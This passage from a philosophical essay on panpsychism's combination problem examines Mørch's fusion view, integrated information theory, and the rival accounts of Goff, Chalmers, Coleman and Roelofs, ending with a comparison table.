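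The argument works only if our experience of agency is accurate and the climber is a fair model of action by mental states. Davidson concluded only that mental states must cause an action "in the right way", so a constitutive panpsychist can agree with him and say that the climber's thought affected his hand, but not in the right way. Horgan thinks that, on reflection, the two kinds of causation are compatible.

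Mørch scores four theories for elegance, assuming that microphysical causal closure holds. Physicalism and constitutive panpsychism each get +1, fusion gets −1, and a dualism on which mind and body both fully cause the same movements gets −2. She thinks only fusion and this dualism preserve agency. She is more certain that we are agents than that the world is elegant, so she prefers fusion.

### Whether dualists can say the same

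Baysan (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, denies that Russellian panpsychists can explain mental causation any better than dualists can. Panpsychists give experience a causal role by making it the basis of what particles do. Baysan objects that this may account for what the experiences of photons and quarks do, but it doesn't explain how a person's thirst makes them drink.

Panpsychists often add that my thirst inherits its causal power from the microexperiences that ground it. But they also argue against dualism from the principle that an effect does not normally have two sufficient causes at once. If they keep this principle, the microexperiences are already sufficient and my thirst has no causal role. If they drop it, the dualist's mind can have physical effects too. Insisting that microexperiences constitute the thirst doesn't help, because this connection is as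 brute as the dualist's laws linking brain and mind. Baysan concludes that panpsychists can't count mental causation as an advantage and the combination problem as a separate disadvantage, because they don't have the advantage until they solve the problem.

Baysan does not discuss fusion, and sets aside views like Mørch's on which an experience is both a quality and a power. The first part of the criticism does not apply to fusion. My thirst does not have to inherit anything, because the experiences it might have inherited from no longer exist.

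The comparison with dualism is harder for Mørch to answer, since fusion also needs unexplained laws. Chalmers suggested to her that a dualist could copy her account by saying that a mental nature replaces the non-mental nature of matter in brains without changing its behaviour. She answers that two radically different natures are much less likely to produce the same behaviour than two sorts of experience are. If wholes do behave in new ways, a dualist can attribute the new behaviour to an emergent mind. Mørch replies that cells do not behave differently enough from particles to require a new kind of thing.

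These replies are reasonable, but they show only that dualism is less elegant, not that it leaves the mind without effects. A weaker form of Baysan's conclusion therefore still holds. Fusion can explain how our experiences affect our behaviour, but so can some kinds of dualism, if we accept stranger laws.

### Integrated information

The account so far doesn't explain why particles should fuse in a brain but not in a table. In *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?* (2018), Mørch looks for an answer in integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. According to IIT, consciousness is correlated with a quantity called integrated information, or Φ (phi).

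Information in this sense is how much a system's present state constrains its own immediate past and future, with outside influences held fixed. It is higher when the system has more possible states, because the present state then rules out more alternatives. To find how integrated this information is, one divides the system into two parts, cuts the connections from one part to the other, and measures how much information is lost. Φ is low if some cut loses very little information.

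If two switches never move, you can work out their past and future just as well by considering each separately as by considering the pair, so the pair has no integration. If each switch instead copies the other's last position, cutting the connection between them destroys information. Mørch notes that present-day computers might match brains in information but have low integration, because connections among their parts are limited and often run only one way.

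To have unified consciousness, a system must have more Φ than any of its parts and more than any larger system it belongs to. This requirement, called the exclusion postulate, means that conscious systems never overlap. Without it, almost everything whose parts interact would have a mind, including single neurons and the galaxy. In the 2023 version of the theory, the maximum must also be unique. As Mørch explains, if overlapping systems tie for the highest Φ, the system with the next highest Φ is conscious instead.

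This rule provides what the fusion view needs. When the Φ of a whole rises above that of its parts, the whole becomes conscious and the parts lose their separate experiences. When it falls below theirs again, the single experience breaks up into many smaller ones. Mørch therefore calls IIT "a kind of fusion view". IIT could also help constitutive panpsychists identify a relation that bonds experiences together. Tononi claims that the theory follows from self-evident truths about experience, but Mørch needs only the claim that consciousness and maximal Φ occur together.

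There is some evidence for this claim. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebrum, but they are poorly interconnected and seem to contribute nothing to consciousness. In deep sleep and epileptic seizures, Φ drops although neural activity stays high or even increases. These findings support a link between consciousness and Φ more than they support exclusion. Exclusion would require the Φ of a sleeping brain to fall below that of some of its parts, and nobody knows whether it does, because researchers cannot measure Φ precisely in anything as complex as a brain.

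It is also unclear whether IIT covers the simplest things, because it defines Φ for systems made of discrete elements, whereas physicists now widely regard particles as excitations of continuous fields. Under one proposed extension, an isolated electron has some Φ, but under others it might not. Although we could use IIT to identify where experiences fuse, it does not remove the objection from physics, because the particles in a system with maximal Φ follow the same laws as those outside it.

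### Brains made of silicon

A more specific conflict arises because Φ depends on the scale at which we describe a system. We can describe a brain as a system of particles or of neurons, with states that last nanoseconds or milliseconds. According to IIT, the right scale, or grain, is the one that gives the highest Φ, which for brains is probably close to the scale of neurons. Anything finer than this grain makes no difference to the experience.

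If someone's neurons were replaced with silicon devices that do the same things at the level of neurons, IIT implies that the person's experience would stay exactly the same. But silicon and carbon contain different numbers of fundamental particles, so the two brains would behave differently at the microscopic level. This is a problem for Russellian panpsychists, who hold that how things are disposed to behave depends on their experiences together with the laws of nature. On their view, the two brains should have the same dispositions, because their experiences and the laws are the same. Mørch calls this the coarse-graining problem.

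Exclusion rules out the reply that the silicon devices have different microexperiences from organic neurons, because under exclusion the parts of a conscious brain have no experiences of their own. Mørch concludes that the two theories are incompatible as they stand.

Dropping exclusion would bring back the many overlapping minds. Without the rule about grain, each brain could contain thousands or billions of separate minds in place of ours, because a brain treated as a system of particles might have less Φ than its own neurons or molecules. Mørch therefore proposes two smaller changes.

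The first option is to let exclusion apply only within a single grain. A brain could then have one experience at the level of neurons while its particles kept theirs, and different particles would account for the different microscopic behaviour. But this works only for constitutive panpsychists, because if the macroexperience is something new, the surviving microexperiences would again leave it no causal role. Even constitutive panpsychists would have to explain how a patch of experience that looks uniformly green could consist of, say, blue and yellow parts.

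The second change lets microscopic structure affect the qualities of an experience without affecting how those qualities are arranged. To the person with a silicon brain, tomatoes and grass would look as different from each other as red and green do to us, but in colours we cannot imagine. Pain would feel different but be just as bad. The shared arrangement would explain why the two brains act alike on a large scale, and the different qualities would explain why they respond differently to microscopic measurement.

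This would also connect two puzzles about combination. Our experience seems to have far less structure than the brain, but far more qualities than we would expect from about 17 types of fundamental particle. Perhaps the missing structure is encoded in the extra qualities.

Only the second change is available to the fusion view, and it would require the qualities of a fused experience to account for everything the particles in a brain do, including how the brain would decompose. Mørch admits that the link between qualities and structure is mysterious, and the phenomenal powers view does not obviously make it less mysterious. We may understand why pain makes someone pull away, but not why experiencing a slightly different shade of green should make a brain decay differently.

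### Why experience should follow Φ

In an online discussion of *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, an earlier draft of Mørch's paper, Luke Roelofs raised the more basic doubt that a law connecting consciousness with maximal Φ would be unlike any law of physics. No physical law favours a particular grain, and the particles in a heavy object keep their own mass even though the whole object has mass too. Roelofs also thinks panpsychists can do without exclusion. If Φ falls during sleep, a dim experience may go unremembered because the parts of the brain that store memories receive too little information to record it.

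Mørch replied that maximal Φ is at least a single, well-defined property that particles and brains could share, and perhaps the best available unless physicists discover something new in the brain. She also thinks it simpler to say that we remember no experience from sleep because we had none. That is simpler, but Φ gives little reason to prefer this explanation because it has not been measured.

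In her 2022 handout, Mørch tentatively suggests why unity would follow Φ. Experience comes in whole units, so the boundaries between units have to fall somewhere. Perhaps they fall around things that interact more strongly with one another than with anything else, as if experience took a "path of least resistance". Such a boundary would sometimes enclose a particle and sometimes part of a brain, and she considers the second case no less natural than the first.

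This makes the law look less arbitrary, since it no longer treats brains as a special case. But it does not explain why experience should spread along strong interactions. "Strongest" also cannot have its usual physical meaning, because the quarks in a proton hold together far more tightly than the neurons in a brain. It must mean something like Φ, so Roelofs's question of why a law of nature should depend on that quantity applies again.

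IIT remains contested. In a 2025 draft, Mørch lists several critics who would abandon exclusion, though the theory's developers never have. Her argument that conscious subjects cannot overlap would support exclusion without relying on IIT, but it doesn't determine which of two overlapping systems is conscious. Scott Aaronson has objected that simple grids, which hardly anyone would suspect of being conscious, can have very high Φ. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, argue that IIT conflicts with some proponents' claim that consciousness and attention can each occur without the other. IIT still has considerable standing among panpsychists. Cermeño Aínsa (2025), in *Evaluating Panpsychism*, treats compatibility with IIT as one of two conditions that make a panpsychist theory more likely to succeed.

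The fusion view could be true even if IIT is false, since Mørch allows that some other maximal relation might mark the boundaries of a mind. But the main rival theories would need an addition to supply such a relation. According to global workspace theory, for example, consciousness arises when a central hub in the brain makes information available to many other systems. A workspace minus one neuron is still a workspace, so the theory as it stands implies many overlapping minds. A defender of fusion would have to add that only the largest workspace is conscious.

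## How Goff, Chalmers, Coleman and Roelofs answer the problem

On Mørch's view, microsubjects cause the macrosubject rather than constitute it, and they do not survive the combination. This requires some odd laws of nature, and other philosophers have looked for an answer with fewer drawbacks. We can compare their proposals with hers by asking whether the microsubjects survive, whether the macrosubject follows from them or is newly produced, and what drawbacks each proposal has.

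### Goff's phenomenal bonding

Philip Goff helped make the combination problem pressing by arguing that we can conceive of our particles having experiences while we have none. He then tried to solve it in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* (2016). There he grants that for any group of subjects, we can conceive of them existing, with all their experiences, without any further subject.

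Someone can also deny, without contradiction, that Lego bricks stacked in a tower make up a further object, the tower. But our concept of a Lego brick does not reveal what plastic ultimately is, so what we can conceive about bricks is a poor guide to what is possible. Goff thinks our concept of pain does reveal what pain is, so he concludes that the small subjects really could exist without a large one.

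This shows only that the existence of small subjects does not by itself guarantee a large one. Some relation between them might still guarantee it, just as parts make an engine only when they are assembled. Goff calls this relation phenomenal bonding and explains why nobody has come across it. We find experience only through introspection, and each of us can introspect only one subject, so we never observe how one subject relates to another. Physics describes relations, but only mathematically.

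The small subjects survive bonding, but it is less clear whether they make up the large one. Mørch treats bonding as the best option for constitutive panpsychists, but Goff leaves room for another reading, on which the large mind might follow from the bonded subjects and still be something further. He compares this to God creating light. If God wills that there be light, it follows that there is light, yet the light is something further that God has created. In a footnote he says that the combination problem, taken as a challenge to constitutive panpsychism, is insoluble. This puts him closer to Mørch than one would expect from the usual labels, though he wants the large mind to follow strictly from the small ones, whereas she claims only that we can partly understand how they produce it.

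### Which things bond

Goff objects to the common-sense view that particles form a subject when they form an organism, or perhaps a brain. He argues that this boundary is vague, since there is no exact moment at which sperm and egg become an organism. Vagueness is harmless in a word like "tall", because we have never chosen among several precise heights. But "conscious" does not seem to have a range of slightly different precise meanings, at least for those who believe that we grasp directly what consciousness is.

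A constitutive panpsychist cannot settle by observation when subjects combine. We have reason to attribute minds to things that talk to us, but no observation shows that a rock lacks one. Goff therefore recommends the simplest rule. "Subjects never combine" is simple but conflicts with our own existence as combined subjects, which leaves "subjects always combine". The spatial relation is the obvious candidate for the relation that bonds them, because it holds among all material things and we do not learn its inner nature from physics. It follows that any collection of material things has a mind, including the collection made up of your nose, someone else's teeth and the planet Venus.

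Mørch finds this "very implausible". Goff can reply that common sense was also wrong about relativity, and that the common-sense rule for when things combine faces the problem of vagueness. Another objection is that if the bonding relation is spatial, bonding does not explain why consciousness seems to come and go with the state of the brain. The particles in a sleeping brain are spatially related just as those in a waking brain are.

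Goff says emergentists have another option. If new minds bring new causal powers, they can look for systems whose behaviour we could not predict from their parts, and then for a relation found only in those systems. Such systems are hard to identify, as the case of the cell showed.

### The appeal to the unknown

Bonding also seems to break Mørch's rule against accepting unknowable natures while a positive candidate is available. Allowing panpsychists to posit a relation that nobody can conceive of would also allow physicalists to posit an unknown feature of neurons. Goff admits that his view is a kind of mysterianism, the position that we cannot understand some of the explanation. He replies that we should believe the most likely theory even if it frustrates us, and that we don't know the real nature of space anyway.

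Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, defends this sort of ignorance. When you see a red square, different areas of your brain may underlie the experience of red and the experience of a square, yet you experience one thing that is both red and square. Everyone has to explain how these experiences come together. Mendelovici suggests that we all lack some key facts about mental combination. This makes the panpsychist's ignorance more respectable, but it does not distinguish panpsychists from physicalists, who can also appeal to ignorance.

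A better reply is to say what bonding is. Miller (2018), in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, argues that we can form a positive concept of it from co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that someone has together, such as the sight of a speaker's face and the sound of her voice. We can conceive of this relation holding between two subjects without introspecting it there. If it did hold between two subjects' experiences, it seems inconceivable that nobody would have both. Miller's bonding relation is therefore no more mysterious in itself than the unity of our own minds.

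We would still need to know where co-consciousness holds. Chalmers poses a dilemma in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016). Suppose that whenever A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, A is also co-conscious with C. If the relation underlies something as widespread as space or causation, it will probably link everything into one giant subject. If co-consciousness does not carry over in this way, we get a vast number of fragmentary subjects, and neither result looks like a population of human minds.

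Mørch suggests that bonding might be the inner nature of the causal relations within a system with maximal Φ, which would rule out minds for tables and arbitrary collections. The proposal would also need her amended exclusion rule for the small subjects to survive.

Chalmers objects that this kind of relation is not fundamental, because it consists of many ordinary causal relations. We would then have to explain how relations that do not bond add up to one that does, which is a new combination problem. Mørch's answer on behalf of the bonding theorist is another appeal to the unknown. If we knew the inner nature of causal relations, she says, we might see how they add up to one that bonds.

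In her later handout, Mørch herself asks why the nature of a causal relation should change into co-consciousness when the relation becomes part of a system with maximal Φ. She concludes that this would be a kind of strong emergence, meaning that something appears that the base does not already contain. It would resemble fusion, since it would transform an existing nature instead of adding a second one. This seems correct. A bonding theorist who uses Φ to get minds of the right size needs an unexplained change at the same point as Mørch does, and loses much of the advantage of a constitutive theory.

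### Goff's conscious universe

Goff later defended a form of cosmopsychism, the view that the universe is the fundamental conscious thing, in *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024). He builds on Jonathan Schaffer's theory that parts depend on wholes, and ultimately on the universe. This picture is attractive partly because it fits a common reading of quantum field theory, on which particles are local disturbances in fields that fill the universe.

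Goff calls his version hybrid cosmopsychism because it combines two kinds of emergence. Subjects emerge strongly, meaning that basic laws of nature bring a person's mind into being. Their phenomenal properties emerge only weakly, which means that they are nothing over and above more basic consciousness. Since a law accounts for each new subject, nobody has to deduce its existence. A person's experiences also do not have to compete with more basic causes, because they are not something extra.

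On this view there are no fundamental microsubjects, so the question of whether they survive doesn't arise. A person is a new subject whose experience already existed. The view requires a conscious universe and special laws for creating subjects. The universe also doesn't look much like a mind, since it is far less tightly organized than a brain or, in its own way, a proton. Chalmers adds that explaining how one large subject gives rise to many smaller ones seems just as hard as explaining how small ones combine.

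Goff may be able to answer Chalmers with his laws, but he still faces Mørch's argument that conscious subjects cannot overlap. If my experiences are also part of the cosmic experience, they belong both to me and to the universe. Goff could reply that a subject with its own law of nature is presumably more than the bundle of experiences Mørch assumes it to be, but he would then have to say what more it is. Her worry about agency also applies, because if my decision is nothing over and above cosmic experience, the universe may be acting rather than me.

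Goff is fairly mild about the emergent theories he hopes to improve on. One objection to them is that if physics is causally closed at the level of particles, an emergent mind has nothing left to cause. He replies that the case for this kind of closure is weaker than many philosophers suppose. Even if we never find gaps in the physical causation of behaviour, that does not count against emergent experiences if they are themselves physical states of the brain. He adds that fusion can accept that experiences are brain states even if those states have microphysical parts, as long as the parts need not be more basic than the whole.

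The other worry is that anyone who accepts special laws for minds might as well be a dualist. Goff answers that panpsychism is still more unified than dualism because it involves only one fundamental kind of property. He does not claim to have refuted fusion, and he offers the hybrid to readers who find these replies unconvincing.

### Chalmers's survey

Chalmers divides the combination problem into three. The first is how small subjects could yield a large one, and the second is how a few basic qualities could yield all the colours, smells and emotions we experience. The third is how microexperiences could yield the structure of our experience. A person's visual field is a spatial array of coloured shapes, and nothing in the brain is arranged quite like it. But if microexperiences are the inner nature of particles, their structure should match that of the particles, and the experience they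 make up should be structured like a brain.

Chalmers regards this mismatch as one of the more powerful arguments against constitutive Russellian panpsychism. He thinks the best reply is that experience matches the information in the brain rather than the brain's physical layout. A visual field, for example, corresponds to visual information that the brain represents. But from the standpoint of physics, this information is only one rather arbitrary aspect of what the brain is doing, and he cannot see why experiences should combine to match it without a special law.

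A complete solution must deal with all three parts of the problem, and a solution to one part may conflict with a solution to another. Bonding, for example, might explain why there is a single subject, but not why that subject sees colours or has a visual field. Fusion explains qualities better, because effects need not be deducible from their causes, but it still requires a law that maps the structure of a brain to the structure of an experience.

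Chalmers then surveys the possible answers. The most familiar answers are constitutive theories on which small experiences jointly make up large ones. On emergent theories, small experiences produce large ones by a law of nature. On identity theories, our experiences belong to something fundamental, which might be a single particle, the whole universe or an entangled quantum system. On other theories, large experiences do not depend on small ones.

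Chalmers thinks emergence avoids the combination problem in the same way dualism does, by making human minds fundamental. It therefore shares dualism's disadvantages, namely a great many fundamental entities and no obvious causal role for the mind. Chalmers does not conclude that emergent panpsychism is false, but he is interested in panpsychism largely because it could explain how the mind can have effects, and emergence seems to remove that advantage.

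Chalmers challenges Seager's version of fusion by asking whether the small subjects exist at the same time as the large one. If they do, the large subject has not replaced them, and James's problem remains. If they come earlier, the relation is causal, and fusion is not a way for small experiences to make up a large one. Chalmers also objects on physical grounds that nothing in the brain appears to fuse. Even if the brain's particles were entangled, and so merged in a sense, their quantum state would not be structured like an experience.

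Mørch accepts that fusion is causal. She disagrees with Chalmers about whether an emergent mind must lack a causal role, arguing that it takes over the role of the experiences it replaces. In a footnote about her thesis, Chalmers questions how a large whole can be more basic than the small things that cause it. The answer may be that the causes come first and then cease to exist, so the whole does not depend on them while it lasts.

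His other, harder question is how two particles that are alike in themselves can differ in whether they have causal powers just because one is in a brain. He makes a similar point about IIT, on which a system could stop having a mind by becoming part of a more integrated system, with no internal change. Mørch can deny that the particles or systems are alike in themselves, because fusion changes their experiential nature. But then different natures produce the same physical behaviour, and the problem of the odd laws returns.

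Chalmers endorses no solution. He thinks bonding and quantum theories deserve the most attention as accounts of subjects. He would also explore a small set of basic qualities, combination by information, and a modest account of awareness. He is not sure that these ideas fit together, and he considers the task extremely difficult.

### Coleman's unexperienced qualities

Sam Coleman began by asking what is special about combining minds. James had denied that anything combines, holding that even water is just the same hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions. In *Mental Chemistry*, Coleman replies that the atoms alter each other when they share electrons, and that the wine, tomatoes and onions in a ragù change one another's flavour. So if minds can't combine, the reason must be something about experience.

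He illustrates this with a story from Ned Block. Tiny conscious aliens build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles, and human settlers eat food made of these ships until their bodies consist of nothing else. It seems obvious that the aliens' thoughts would not add up to the settlers', so little minds inside a large body seem irrelevant to the mind of the whole.

In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2016), Coleman defends panqualityism, the view that the world ultimately consists of qualities like those we experience, except that nobody experiences them. For example, there could be redness that no one sees. Strictly speaking, this is a rival to panpsychism, because the basic things have no experiences. Coleman argues that the problem of combining subjects, which panqualityism doesn't face, leaves panpsychism without a motivation.

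On Coleman's view, there are no small subjects, so none has to survive being combined into a larger one, which he thinks is impossible. A large mind consists of qualities organized in the right way. Coleman must then explain how anyone becomes aware of these qualities. According to Chalmers, he gives a functional account, on which awareness of a quality depends on what certain states do in the brain. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of all the same qualities and functions with nobody aware of anything. Those who reject physicalism because function does not seem to guarantee experience can hardly assume that it guarantees awareness.

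Coleman rejects this objection. James later held that when we look inward we find only qualities, and no awareness beyond them, which suggests one way to resist the objection. If awareness has no feel of its own, the usual arguments against functional accounts of feeling might not apply to it. But a pain that hurts someone surely differs from a similar quality that exists in a rock and hurts no one, and we wanted to explain this difference.

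Mørch notes an older objection, associated with Berkeley, that when we try to conceive of an unexperienced quality, we only imagine how it would be if someone experienced it. On her phenomenal powers view, unexperienced qualities would also lack the one kind of causal power she thinks we understand. This second objection affects Coleman only if he accepts her view of causation, but it makes his solution hard for Mørch to adopt.

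### Roelofs's composite subjects

Luke Roelofs accepts that small subjects exist and denies that they prevent a large one from existing. Roelofs defends this view, combinationism, in a doctoral thesis and a later book (2019), both called *Combining Minds*. It holds that conscious subjects can have other conscious subjects as parts, and that subjects can share experiences. As Chalmers describes the proposal, a whole inherits experiences from its parts. In one version, every whole does so, perhaps because wholes inherit all fundamental properties from their parts, as a body has mass because its particles do. In another, a whole inherits experiences only if its parts stand in the right relations.

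This is the most straightforward way for a mind to be nothing over and above smaller minds. It requires no law that destroys the small subjects and no second set of experiences to compete with theirs as causes. If a particle's experience has effects, so does mine, because they are the same experience.

We don't seem to notice billions of tiny experiences in ourselves. Roelofs suggests this is because high-level mental processes confuse the basic qualities with one another, so that they appear to us as something different. Chalmers adds in defence that introspection may reveal what an experience of red is like without revealing everything that makes up a particular instance of it. But Chalmers doubts that the inheritance principle holds by necessity, since we can apparently conceive of the particles having their experiences while the whole inherits none of them. Roelofs would then need necessary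 truths that reasoning could not uncover, and panpsychists usually refuse to let physicalists appeal to such truths.

Mørch has two objections. She argues that conscious subjects cannot overlap, and that without exclusion there would be far too many minds. Roelofs avoids the first objection by allowing that even a person's visual experience may be a subject inside that person.

In the online discussion of Mørch's paper, Roelofs answers that panpsychists have already accepted far more consciousness than common sense allows, so they have little reason to object to more of it. Just as many physical objects overlap, and we do not usually conclude that most of them don't exist. Roelofs would still use integrated information, but only to explain which minds are complex, not which things are conscious.

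Roelofs gives a good reply to anyone who rejects overlapping minds merely because they are strange. The reply also counts against Mørch's reliance on exclusion, since on Roelofs's view there is no special moment at which small subjects must disappear. But it does not answer Chalmers's doubt about inheritance, and it makes the self hard to locate. If almost the same mind belongs to my brain and to my brain minus one neuron, it is unclear which of them I am, or which decides to raise my arm.

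| View | Do small subjects survive? | Is the large mind derivable or new? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | No, they turn into the large one | New, but partly intelligible as an effect | Different experiences must produce the same physical behaviour |
| Phenomenal bonding | Yes | Derivable, if we knew the bonding relation | An unknown relation, and a mind for every collection if that relation is spatial |
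| Hybrid cosmopsychism | None are fundamental | The subject is new, its experiences are not | A conscious universe and special laws that create subjects |
| Panqualityism | There are none | Derivable from qualities and their organization, if awareness is functional | Awareness remains hard to explain |
| Composite subjects | Yes, and they share experiences with the whole | Derivable, if wholes must inherit experiences | A vast number of overlapping minds |
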